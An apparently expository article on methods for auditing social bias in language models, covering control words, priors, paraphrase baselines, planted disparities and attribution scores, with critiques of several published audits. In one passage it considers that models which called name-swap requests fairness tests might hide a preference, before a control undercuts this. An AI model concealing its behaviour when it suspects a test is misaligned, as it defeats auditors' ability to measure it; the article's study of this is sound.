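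The revised score also has limits. For gender, the control group isn't neutral, so a positive f could mean that the model links girls with softness, boys with determination, or both. For nationalities, a stereotype about Ethiopia might also apply to a random replacement such as Sudan, and f would then be too small. Pikuliak and colleagues also noticed that some Slovak results flipped when they changed a sentence from the present tense to the past.

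A similar test used CrowS-Pairs, which keeps the statement the same and changes the group. The control therefore changes the statement, turning "Women don't know how to drive" and the version about men into "Women know how to drive" and its counterpart. Negating the stereotype hardly changed the average score, which went from 0.32 to 0.28. With only 66 items, the margins of error were larger than the scores, but the scores of individual items before and after negation were strongly correlated. Models of RoBERTa's size handle negation badly.

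The CrowS-Pairs score includes shared words that have nothing to do with the stereotype. The results became clearer when the researchers counted only the trait word. In the StereoSet gender sentences, the log-probability of the stereotyped word was 0.086 higher for the original group than for the control group, and that of the opposing word was 0.099 lower. The two shifts add up to 0.185, which equals f apart from rounding. The two words therefore contributed about equally to the bias.

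### Sentences without gendered words

A third kind of control removes the stereotype. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested 28 language models on sentences in which no word was strongly associated with either gender. Much like Valentini and Fernandez Slezak, they scored each word by its PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he". They counted co-occurrences within a ten-word window in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They chose 500 words with scores close to zero, had ChatGPT write sentences around them, and made a "he" and a "she" version of each sentence. They then discarded any sentence containing a word whose score was further from zero than a set limit. One sentence they kept was "We appreciate that she's here."

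The researchers counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. On the shortest sentences (up to five words), the models were neutral only 9% to 41% of the time. In the example above, 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and removing duplicates from the training text had no consistent effect.

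The direction of the preference varied. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which a model preferred "she" minus the percentage in which it preferred "he". The second column covers WinoBias, an older benchmark about people in various occupations, filtered the same way.

| Model | Short new sentences | WinoBias, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | +58 | −72 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | −72 |
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 |
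| Llama 2 70B | −27 | −65 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −63 |

Belem and colleagues conclude that bias doesn't come only from gendered words and may not be a simple effect of the training data. They looked for patterns in the sentences that might explain the preferences and found none. Their score doesn't subtract either pronoun's prior probability, so a general preference for one of them would count as bias. But the greater frequency of "he" can't be the whole explanation, because it would favour "he" everywhere, and half of the models in the table favoured "she" in the short sentences. Individual models also didn't prefer the same pronoun in every sentence. Based on the published percentages, OLMo 7B preferred "she" in about 65% of the short sentences and "he" in about 18%.

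The filter may also have missed some gendered sentences, because it checks one word at a time and several neutral words can together suggest a man or a woman. Tightening the limit changed the share of neutral sentences by at most 1.3 percentage points in the short set. This is weak evidence that gendered words don't matter, because the set was built from neutral words and had few gendered ones left to remove.

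Auditors can best use these sentences as a baseline. If OLMo prefers "she" in 65% of short neutral sentences, then preferring "she" in 65% of short sentences about nurses is not evidence of a stereotype. But the controls must have the same form as the test sentences. The three models that leaned towards "she" in the short sentences leaned heavily towards "he" in WinoBias, so a correction based on one set would make the errors in the other worse.

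### How much any rewording changes the answer

Changing the group in a prompt also changes its wording, and models often change their answers after trivial rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this background sensitivity by comparing the effect of changing a group with that of a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the tokens. Their first test used 919 medical questions for which the patient's gender was irrelevant.

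| Model | Answers changed by swapping gender | Answers changed by paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 7.4% | 6.0% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the larger model. Without the paraphrases, an auditor might have reported that gender affects one in seven of the smaller model's diagnoses.

A control paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the change of gender it is compared with. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one medical question in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they changed 60%. Using a heavy paraphrase as the control would therefore make a one-word change of gender look harmless.

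Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study, which had reported that changing gender and style affects models' medical advice. Only 5 of their 120 comparisons between these changes and matched paraphrases were significant. All five involved colourful language, such as exclamations, in the smaller of two models, and none involved gender. Comparing the changes only with the model's random variation between runs would have been too lenient. The effect of the change exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of model, question and change, but it exceeded the effect of a paraphrase in only 2 of those 14.

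Most of these comparisons measure the size of a change but not its direction, which can hide a real bias. Suppose paraphrasing raises or lowers the log-odds of an answer by 1 at random, while changing "he" to "she" always lowers them by 0.5. Paraphrasing has a larger effect on each prompt, but over many prompts its effects average out to about zero, while the average effect of changing the gender is still -0.5.

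Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had Qwen3 32B decide whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender altered the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which was highly significant. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. Because d(w, c) keeps its sign, an auditor can detect this kind of bias by averaging it over many prompts.

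The paraphrase baseline can also be too strict. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the background effect larger and a real bias harder to distinguish from it. In a test on decisions such as loans, Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds shifted by up to 1.00 depending on the person's race, gender or age, but none of the 14 comparisons was significant against paraphrases. The test couldn't separate a bias from ordinary sensitivity to wording, so the result doesn't establish that the model treats people equally.

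### Checking that an audit could find a bias

A negative result means little unless the audit could have found a bias of the size in question. Yang and colleagues checked their method by swapping the gender terms and asking "Is this patient male?", a question whose answer had to change. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 87% of the time. They also raised each patient's age by one year, which shouldn't affect the answer. Four of their five measures found no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline.

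These checks use an enormous effect and one that should be zero, whereas most real biases lie somewhere between. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of known size in their data to see how small a bias their analysis could detect. They had sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. This is what the analysis recovered from disparities planted in the rankings of patients:

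| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. An earlier study of charitable aid reported a penalty of 0.067 rank positions for one group, and the planted disparities don't show that the audit could detect a penalty that small. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected more rankings of job applicants, which put any penalty for Black applicants below 0.052 positions. For borrowers and patients, a penalty of 0.067 remains possible.

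Planting a disparity in the rankings tests the statistical analysis, but not whether the names triggered racial associations in the models, which Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure. An auditor can easily apply the same check to word probabilities. They can add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-probability of "lazy" after mentions of one group and see whether the analysis detects a difference of about that size.

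The models were given four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups, and ranked them equal every time. The models usually described such requests as tests of fairness, so they might have been hiding a preference. But in another control, they also ranked applicants equal every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular.

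Controls fail if the auditor distributes them unevenly. In a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The schedule had happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by only −0.01 points.

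### When no control word fits

The group word itself is the hardest word to match, and no single group word has a perfect control. A control for "Mauritians" should be an equally rare nationality with no associations, but every real nationality has some. An invented nationality such as "Blorvians" doesn't appear in the training text, so it can't match the frequency of "Mauritians". It isn't free of associations either, because models infer them from the form of a name. GPT-2 XL, for example, described an invented person named Serok Nuvrome as a citizen of Ukraine.

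The group word often doesn't need a perfectly matched control word. In the revised score of Pikuliak and colleagues, any effect that a rare group name has equally on both trait words cancels out. Rarity distorts the score only if it affects the two trait words differently, for example if an unfamiliar name made common adjectives more likely. Choosing trait words of equal frequency largely prevents that, and there are enough adjectives to make this feasible. But a model may still have learned little of any kind about a rare group. All its associations with that group would then be weak, and a comparison with a familiar group would make the model look fairer to the rare one.

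Each control group has associations of its own, and averaging over many groups reduces their effect. If these associations vary between nationalities with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-probability, a single control group has a typical error of 0.6, an average of ten has 0.19, and an average of forty has 0.09. The errors shrink like this only if they are unrelated. Forty wealthy European nationalities would share many associations, and averaging wouldn't remove those.

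An auditor can also rank the tested group among the controls by score. With 19 controls, the tested group has a 5% probability of ranking first by chance. Lowering that to 1% takes 99 controls. There are only about two hundred countries, so an auditor who requires close matches in frequency will run out of nationalities well before reaching 99.

Regression makes use of groups that don't match closely. The auditor measures the trait's score for many groups and fits a line:

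expected score = a + b · ln(frequency) + k · (number of tokens)

The estimate for each group is its measured score minus the score expected from its word frequency. Suppose that for single-token names the expected score is 0.40 − 0.15 · ln(frequency per million words). A group mentioned once in ten million words then has an expected score of about 0.75. If its measured score is 1.90, its estimate is about 1.15. For the rarest groups, the estimate depends heavily on whether the formula has the right shape, because few other groups are available to check it.

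Using regression to adjust for word frequency can also remove part of the association being measured. If newspapers seldom mention a poor country except to report its wars, its name will be both rare and linked to violence, and the regression may attribute part of the stereotype to rarity. Since the unadjusted estimate may include a frequency effect, reporting both estimates shows how much the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

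Crossing the factors avoids some of this overlap. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) sorted 686 first names by race, gender and number of tokens, with at most 30 names in each combination. They then examined which wrong answers a BERT model chose in multiple-choice questions about people with those names. The pattern of errors nearly always distinguished names associated with different races, even when the names had the same gender and number of tokens. It also distinguished names with different numbers of tokens within the same race and gender. But the study didn't sort the names by frequency, so differences in frequency could account for part of either result.

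An auditor who can train the model can also invent a word and control its frequency. Zhang and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach models about invented countries. Similarly, an auditor could add a made-up nationality to the training text as often as the real one appears, in sentences that don't describe its people's character. Using several invented names would reduce the influence of any one name's form. This method is practical for small models but expensive for large ones, and the result would apply only to the model trained on the altered text.

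## What scores for input words add up to

Priors and control words correct the probability of a word in a whole sentence. An attribution method divides that probability, or another output, among the input words. For "Mauritians are lazy", it might assign most of the probability of "lazy" to "Mauritians" and a little to "are". Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the output differently, but the same rule determines what their scores add up to. An auditor can use that rule to work out which frequency effects the scores contain.

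### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. A word enters a language model as an embedding, so it has one gradient for each number in the list. If F is the output and x_i is one of the numbers, two simple scores are:

gradient score = ∂F/∂x_i

gradient × input score = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

Auditors then combine the numbers into one score per word, either by adding them, which keeps the sign, or by taking their overall size, which loses it.

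A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes around the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show why this is a problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, using the function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives x no credit, even though F would be 0 if x were 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and adds up the gradients along a straight line to the real input x:

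IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂x_i, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of zeros as the baseline. Bau Lab's notes list alternatives, such as padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text.

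Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the n words of the input. Let v(S) be the output when the model sees only the words in the set S and the baseline replaces the rest. The score of word i is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where |S| is the number of words in S. The weights describe a simple procedure. Start with every word hidden, reveal them one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when word i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Twenty words already have more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

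### The sum rule

For both methods, the scores add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline:

sum of all scores = F(x) − F(x′)

Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output with every word visible and its output with every word hidden. When the words are revealed one at a time in a given order, each word's change starts from the output reached after the previous word, so the changes sum to that difference. The sum is the same in every order, so averaging over the orders leaves it unchanged.

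For integrated gradients, the rate at which F changes along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x is the sum of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i over all inputs. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in F.

Simpler methods don't generally satisfy the rule. Suppose a sentence contains both "greedy" and "grasping", and either word alone is enough to produce the prediction. A method that scores each word by deleting only that word gives both a score of zero, although deleting both would change the prediction.

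The rule fixes the total of the scores but not how a method divides it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number everywhere on the straight line between the baseline and the real input. Shapley values assign half to each input. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

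The baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only x₂ differs from its baseline value. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

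Integrated gradients scores still depend on the auditor's choice of baseline and output, despite the mathematical arguments for the method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four sets of conditions.

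The choice of method makes no difference in one common case, when the baseline and the real input differ in a single one-token word. That word's score must equal the whole change in the output. Suppose an auditor uses "Swedes are" as the baseline for "Mauritians are" and takes the log-probability of "lazy" as the output. The score of "Mauritians" is ln p(lazy | Mauritians are) − ln p(lazy | Swedes are), which the auditor could have calculated by running the model twice, without any attribution method.

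### What cancels depends on the output

If the baseline hides the informative part of the context, the model's output on it is the prior for the predicted word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction. This may be impossible for a common word, because its prior may be well above zero. The scores then add up to the change from the prior, and the size of that change depends on the scale used for the output.

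Suppose a sentence triples the probability of every group word, whichever group it names:

| Group word | Prior | Probability with the sentence | Total score, probability | Total score, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Control | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

When the output is probability, A scores ten times as high as B purely because of word frequency, since the sentence affects both equally. When the output is log-probability, both score 1.10, and subtracting the control word's 1.10 leaves zero.

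Subtracting the control word's 0.04 doesn't help on the probability scale. It leaves +0.16 for A and −0.02 for B, which would suggest that the sentence favours A and counts against B.

The general formulas use the terms from the first section, with p₀(w) for the prior, s(c) for the shared shift and d(w, c) for the group-specific part:

total for ln p = s(c) + d(w, c)

total for p = p₀(w) · ( exp(s(c) + d(w, c)) − 1 )

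The first total equals the log of the ratio between the word's probability and its prior. The second total has the prior as a factor, so a common word gets a larger score than a rare one for the same relative change.

The same thing happens to the scores of individual words. Suppose the sentence has two informative words. The first alone doubles the probability of every group word, and the second alone multiplies it by 1.5. The Shapley values are:

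| Output | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Probability of B | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability of A or B | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

Plain gradients have the same problem, because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of ln p. If one prediction is ten times as probable as another, its gradient scores are ten times as large for the same relative effect on probability.

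Logits are a third possible output. The scores for a word's logit add up to s(c) + d(w, c) plus the change in the logarithm of the softmax total. That change cancels when an auditor compares two predictions for the same input and baseline. The total for a single logit is hard to interpret, because a word's logit can rise while its probability falls.

Software makes it easy to overlook this choice. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit that lets users attribute logits, probabilities, log-probabilities and other quantities. According to the paper, attribution commonly uses logits or probabilities. Two audits that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore have removed different things.

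### Why one word and not another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, computed scores for an output that compares two predictions. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary methods usually attribute this to the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. Comparing "barking" with "crying" shows the influence of "dog", and comparing it with "walking" shows the influence of "stop".

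The word used for comparison is called the foil. With logits u, the contrastive output is

F = u(target) − u(foil) = ln p(target) − ln p(foil)

Yin and Neubig used this kind of output with gradients, with gradient × input and with erasure, which replaces one word's embedding with zeros.

"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" tested the scores on 12 types of grammatical sentence in which a known word determines the right answer. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched the known word better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores sometimes matched it no better than random numbers. For most scoring methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the known word and the prediction. Scores are easier to check on grammar than on bias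 because the correct explanation is known.

Used with integrated gradients or Shapley values, a contrastive output can make both of the corrections an auditor needs. The baseline removes the priors of the target and the foil. If the context shifts both equally, the shared shift cancels as well, and the total is

d(target, c) − d(foil, c)

Choosing a foil is therefore the same task as choosing a control word. In the previous section's example, naming a group raised the log-probability of "lazy" by 2.89, "clumsy" by 1.79 and "tidy" by 0.69. The total is 1.10 if the foil is "clumsy" and 2.20 if it is "tidy", which doesn't match "lazy" in tone.

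A contrast between probabilities lacks this advantage. In the tripling example, A's probability exceeds B's by 0.09 before the sentence and 0.27 after it, so the scores would add up to 0.18. With log-probabilities, they would add up to zero. Inseq's built-in contrast uses the difference in probability.

Sarti and colleagues tried contrasts on gender bias in translation from Turkish, which uses the pronoun "o" for "he", "she" and "it". A translation model received "O bir ___" ("He/she is a ___") with 49 occupations and chose "she" for only five. The researchers compared the model's results for "she" and "he" with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States:

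| Measure | Rank correlation with women's share |
|---|---|
| Probability of the pronoun | −0.44 |
| Gradient score of the occupation | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input score of the occupation | −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients score of the occupation | 0.17 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant. Sarti and colleagues take it as support for contrastive methods, and it shows that comparing the two pronouns reveals a stereotype. But the attribution scores added little. Two of the three scores for the Turkish pronoun had significant correlations, of 0.22 and 0.23, but the scores for the occupation, the only word that changed between sentences, had no clear relation to the stereotype. One possible reason is that the researchers used the overall size of each word's numbers, which discards the sign and breaks the sum rule.

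### An audit of five open models

The sum rule is especially useful for checking a recent audit of bias against Jews, Muslims and other groups. In *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure bias in models that refuse to complete hateful sentences. When they asked directly, Mistral filled in the blank, Llama 3 repeated the prompt and Gemma 2 returned nothing. Their method doesn't need the model to answer, because it uses the probability the model assigns to each possible answer.

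They compiled 1,000 sentences, which they call probes, such as "___ control the world". A hundred came from hateful text that an earlier study had drawn out of a language model, ten for each of ten groups. The other 900 came from a collection of social stereotypes, 50 for each of 18 groups, and had 20 candidate answers. For each probe, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the Shapley value φ_j(g) of each descriptive word j for each candidate group g, with a mask placeholder as the baseline.
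2. Average over the m descriptive words to get a(g).
3. Apply softmax across the groups: α(g) = exp(a(g)) / (sum of exp(a(h)) over every group h).
4. Average α(g) over all the probes.

An unbiased model is supposed to give every group the same average. The researchers measure overall bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that even split.

The models tested were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Jews were among the three highest-scoring groups in four of the five models. Mistral and Gemma 2 showed substantial antisemitic bias, and Llama 2 and Gemma 2 showed considerable bias against Muslims. Gemma 2 scored much worse on both than the older Gemma. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of probes, with Llama 3 showing the lowest overall bias.

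Overall word frequency in English doesn't explain these results alone, since "women", "men", "black" and "white" are all more common than "Jews" and should then have ranked first. But a model might give "Jews" or "Muslims" a higher probability than other groups whenever a prompt calls for an identity group, even without a stereotype. The relevant prior is therefore the probability of each group in this prompt with the descriptive words hidden.

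#### What the score measures

The published formulas use probabilities, and by the sum rule the Shapley values for a group add up to the change in its probability. The average in step 2 is therefore

a(g) = ( p(g | probe) − p₀(g) ) / m

The audit subtracts priors, but on the probability scale. It doesn't need Shapley values, since two runs of the model give the same average score as calculating them exactly over every subset of words. Because the audit divides by m, the number of descriptive words, a probe with six gets half the score of one with three for the same change in probability.

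In the tripling example with one descriptive word, A gets a score of 0.20 and B gets 0.02. Suppose the audit has ten candidate groups, one like A and nine like B. After softmax, A has 11.7% and each of the others has 9.8%. The audit would report a bias against A, although the probe had the same relative effect on every group.

Softmax has also shrunk a tenfold difference to a ratio of 1.2, and it would shrink a real bias in the same way. With ten groups and one descriptive word, no group could score above about 25%, even if the probe raised its probability from 0 to 1. With three descriptive words, the limit is about 14%. Some small differences in the final scores could therefore reflect large differences in the model, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

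The scores depend on which words the probabilities cover. If the researchers rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 across the candidate groups, tripling every group's probability would leave the shares unchanged and every score at zero. The scores would still depend on each group's prior, because doubling a group's odds raises a share of 0.30 by 0.16 but a share of 0.01 by only 0.01.

Without that rescaling, a model that refuses to answer can look fair. If a model puts nearly all its probability on repeating the prompt, every group's probability is tiny, so the changes are tiny too, and softmax turns them into an almost even split. This might have made Llama 3 look fairer, but it can't explain all the results, because Gemma 2 also failed to answer directly and still showed strong bias.

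A Shapley value can be negative, although the paper states that each one lies between 0 and 1. If a descriptive word lowers a group's probability from 0.10 to 0.04, its contribution is −0.06. Negative values are unavoidable across the whole vocabulary because the probabilities add up to 1 with and without the descriptive words, so any increase requires a decrease elsewhere. The paper's mistake doesn't affect the final scores, which softmax keeps between 0 and 1, but it could lead a reader to overlook words that lower a group's probability.

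The audit also has a statistical guarantee that limits its sampling error for a given number of probes. With 100 probes and ten groups, the formula gives a margin of 0.17 at 95% confidence, which is larger than the 0.10 each group would have in an even split. With 900 probes and 20 groups, the margin is 0.06, compared with an even share of 0.05. The real sampling error is probably much smaller, because the scores vary over a narrow range. But the guarantee assumes random sampling, whereas the researchers selected probes by hand or to represent common themes. It also covers only how precisely the audit estimates a score, so it can't show whether the score reflects prejudice or word frequency.

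Averaging the audit's scores creates another problem. If a model linked each stereotype only with the group it was originally about, and with equal strength, then with ten probes per group every group would have the same average. The audit would rate the model unbiased even though it had learned every stereotype. A high average instead means that the model associates hateful sentences in general with one group. That would be serious if it remained after correcting for priors, but it differs from recalling a particular stereotype.

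#### What the factual checks establish

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on facts using Llama 3 8B. With "Holocaust" as the descriptive word, Jews scored highest among Muslims, Jews, Mexicans, Black people and Christians. In a second test, Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic all fitted the prompt and got similar scores.

The first check is useful evidence that the score responds to a very strong association, but it doesn't show that the score ignores frequency. Showing that would require a fact about a rarely mentioned group, with more common groups as alternatives. The tennis players are all famous, so their priors may be similar. Softmax also pushes scores together, so similar scores are weak evidence that the method treats equally good answers alike.

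The researchers also reworded the prompt four times and got similar results on ten probes. This makes it less likely that the results came from one particular wording, but a group with a high prior could still have a high prior in all five versions.

The conference paper reports no control matched for word frequency, though it refers readers to an expanded version for supplementary material. Neutral sentences in the same prompt, such as "___ live in many countries", would be one kind of control. If Jews scored highest on those too, the result for hateful sentences would be weak evidence of prejudice.

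Replacing probabilities with log-probabilities would remove most of the dependence on priors. Without the division by m, exp(a(g)) would equal p(g | probe) / p₀(g), and the softmax step would turn these ratios into shares. In the tripling example, each of the ten groups would get 10%. But BehnamGhader and Milios abandoned this same calculation because rare groups dominated it, so the audit would still need control groups of similar frequency.

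### Preferences of the methods themselves

Even with a suitable output and baseline, an attribution method may favour certain words for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, note that some studies suggest explanations from such methods can help detect and reduce bias, while others question their reliability. Part of the difficulty is telling how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the method.

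In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT to predict randomly assigned labels for sequences of 20 tokens. Because the labels were random, the models had nothing to learn and, as expected, did no better than chance. The researchers then recorded which token received the highest score from each of six attribution methods, using ten copies of each model.

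In one dataset, every token was "table", "the" or a full stop, in random order. Without a preference, each of the three would rank first equally often. The table shows the distance from that even split, from 0 for no preference to 1 for the greatest possible distance.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.14 |
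| Integrated gradients × input | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Partition SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| LIME (fits a simple model to altered inputs) | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The methods give different results for the same models, so the tendency of scores to favor particular words and positions can't come from the models alone. Scores favored particular positions less in ModernBERT than in BERT, but favored particular words more. Plain gradients tended to favor particular positions most strongly.

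These preferences are consistent with the sum rule. When a model has learned nothing, the scores may add up to nearly zero, but a method can still give one word a positive score and another an equally large negative one. It can also divide a small total unevenly. The top-ranked word then looks important, even though the input hardly affected the prediction.

Kamp and colleagues also tested models that had learned almost perfectly to recognise sentences about causes and effects. For BERT, LIME mostly picked out relevant verbs such as "produce" and "increases". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked out some relevant verbs, but also punctuation, words like "the" and topic words such as "temperature". ModernBERT may have used some of those words, so it is harder here to tell whether their selection is due to the method or the model.

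The experiments didn't test group words, and they didn't isolate the effect of frequency, since "table" and "the" also differ in grammar and meaning. But the experiments do suggest a useful control for a bias audit. An auditor could train a copy of the model on the same sentences with random labels and count how often the group word has the top attribution score. If "Mauritians" ranks first in 60% of sentences with the real labels and 55% with random ones, most of its apparent importance doesn't depend on what the model learned from the real labels.

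Standard checks may miss the problem. Two common tests measure how much a prediction changes when the highest-scoring words are removed or when only those words are kept. On one of the random datasets, Kamp and colleagues found that both tests gave values close to zero for every method, including plain gradients, which had strong biases.

### Scoring the words two sentences share

*A Novel Interpretability Metric for Explaining Bias in Language Models* (2024) introduced another kind of score, computed without gradients or Shapley values, for the words shared by both sentences in a CrowS-Pairs pair. *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) adapted it to Filipino. In one of that paper's pairs, Mr. Reyes always reprimands his female helper in one sentence and his male helper in the other. The score estimates whether a shared word such as "reprimands" pushes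 the model towards the more stereotyped sentence.

The method masks the shared word u in each sentence and compares the model's predictions with G, a distribution that gives the real word a probability of 1:

b(u) = distance(P_more, G) − distance(P_less, G)

P_more and P_less are the predictions in the more and less biased sentence. A negative score means that the word is more probable in the more biased one. The formula uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which here depends only on p, the probability of the real word:

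distance² = 1 + ½ · ( p · log₂ p − (1 + p) · log₂(1 + p) )

The score compares the same word in two contexts, so its prior would cancel on the log scale. On this scale it doesn't, as these invented numbers show:

| Shared word | Less biased sentence | More biased sentence | b(u) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common trait word | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.17 | +1.10 |
| Rare trait word | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 | +1.10 |
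| Grammatical word | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.12 |

Both trait words become three times as probable, but the common one's score is almost six times the rare one's. The grammatical word's probability barely changes, yet its score is more than three times the rare trait word's.

For words that are single tokens, the sign of the score is still correct. Gamboa and colleagues looked for the topics with the largest share of words that push towards bias, so their main finding is more robust than a ranking by the size of the scores would be. In four models, these topics included people, objects and relationships, whereas the earlier work on English had found crime, sexual behaviour and helping.

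Scores are less reliable for words that split into several tokens, because the method averages the tokens' scores. The Filipino word "nakikipagtalik" ("having sex"), for example, has five meaningful parts. Suppose a word has two tokens, one that behaves like the rare trait word in the table and one that behaves like the grammatical word. Their average score is about +0.04, which suggests that the word reduces bias. But the whole word's probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, has become about 2.7 times as high in the biased sentence. Adding the tokens' changes in log-probability would give the correct sign.

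Even a score with the correct sign can reflect a shift that other words in the same position would share. In the English study, "molest" had the lowest score in a sentence pair about sexual orientation, and the paper suggests that ALBERT may have learned homophobic biases in the context of crime. Testing that would require scoring control verbs in the same blank.

### Averaging over every possible word

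The choice of baseline remains a weakness of most methods, because a mask or an embedding of zeros may be unlike anything in the training text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace the baseline with an average over every token that could have filled the position:

score of a token = ln( p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown) )

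The denominator is a weighted average:

p(response | token unknown) = sum over every token v of p(v | rest of the prompt) · p(response | prompt with v)

A language model that only continues text doesn't directly give p(v | rest of the prompt), since the rest includes words that come after v. Bayes' rule supplies it from quantities the model does give:

p(v | rest) is proportional to p(v | words before) · p(words after | words before and v)

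The score uses logarithms, so it removes the response's prior probability. By Bayes' rule, it also equals ln( p(token | rest, response) / p(token | rest) ), which is the PMI of the token and the response, given the rest of the prompt. A negative score means the response would be more probable, on average, if the token were unknown.

Suppose only three words could fill the blank in "The ___ are", and the response is "lazy":

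| Group word | Probability of filling the blank | Probability of "lazy" after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| Swedes | 0.39 | 0.001 | −0.50 |
| Mauritians | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.29 |

Each score compares the probability of "lazy" for one group with the weighted average, 0.00165, so the other groups serve as controls without the auditor having to choose them. The comparison covers only one trait, so the auditor also needs control words for "lazy".

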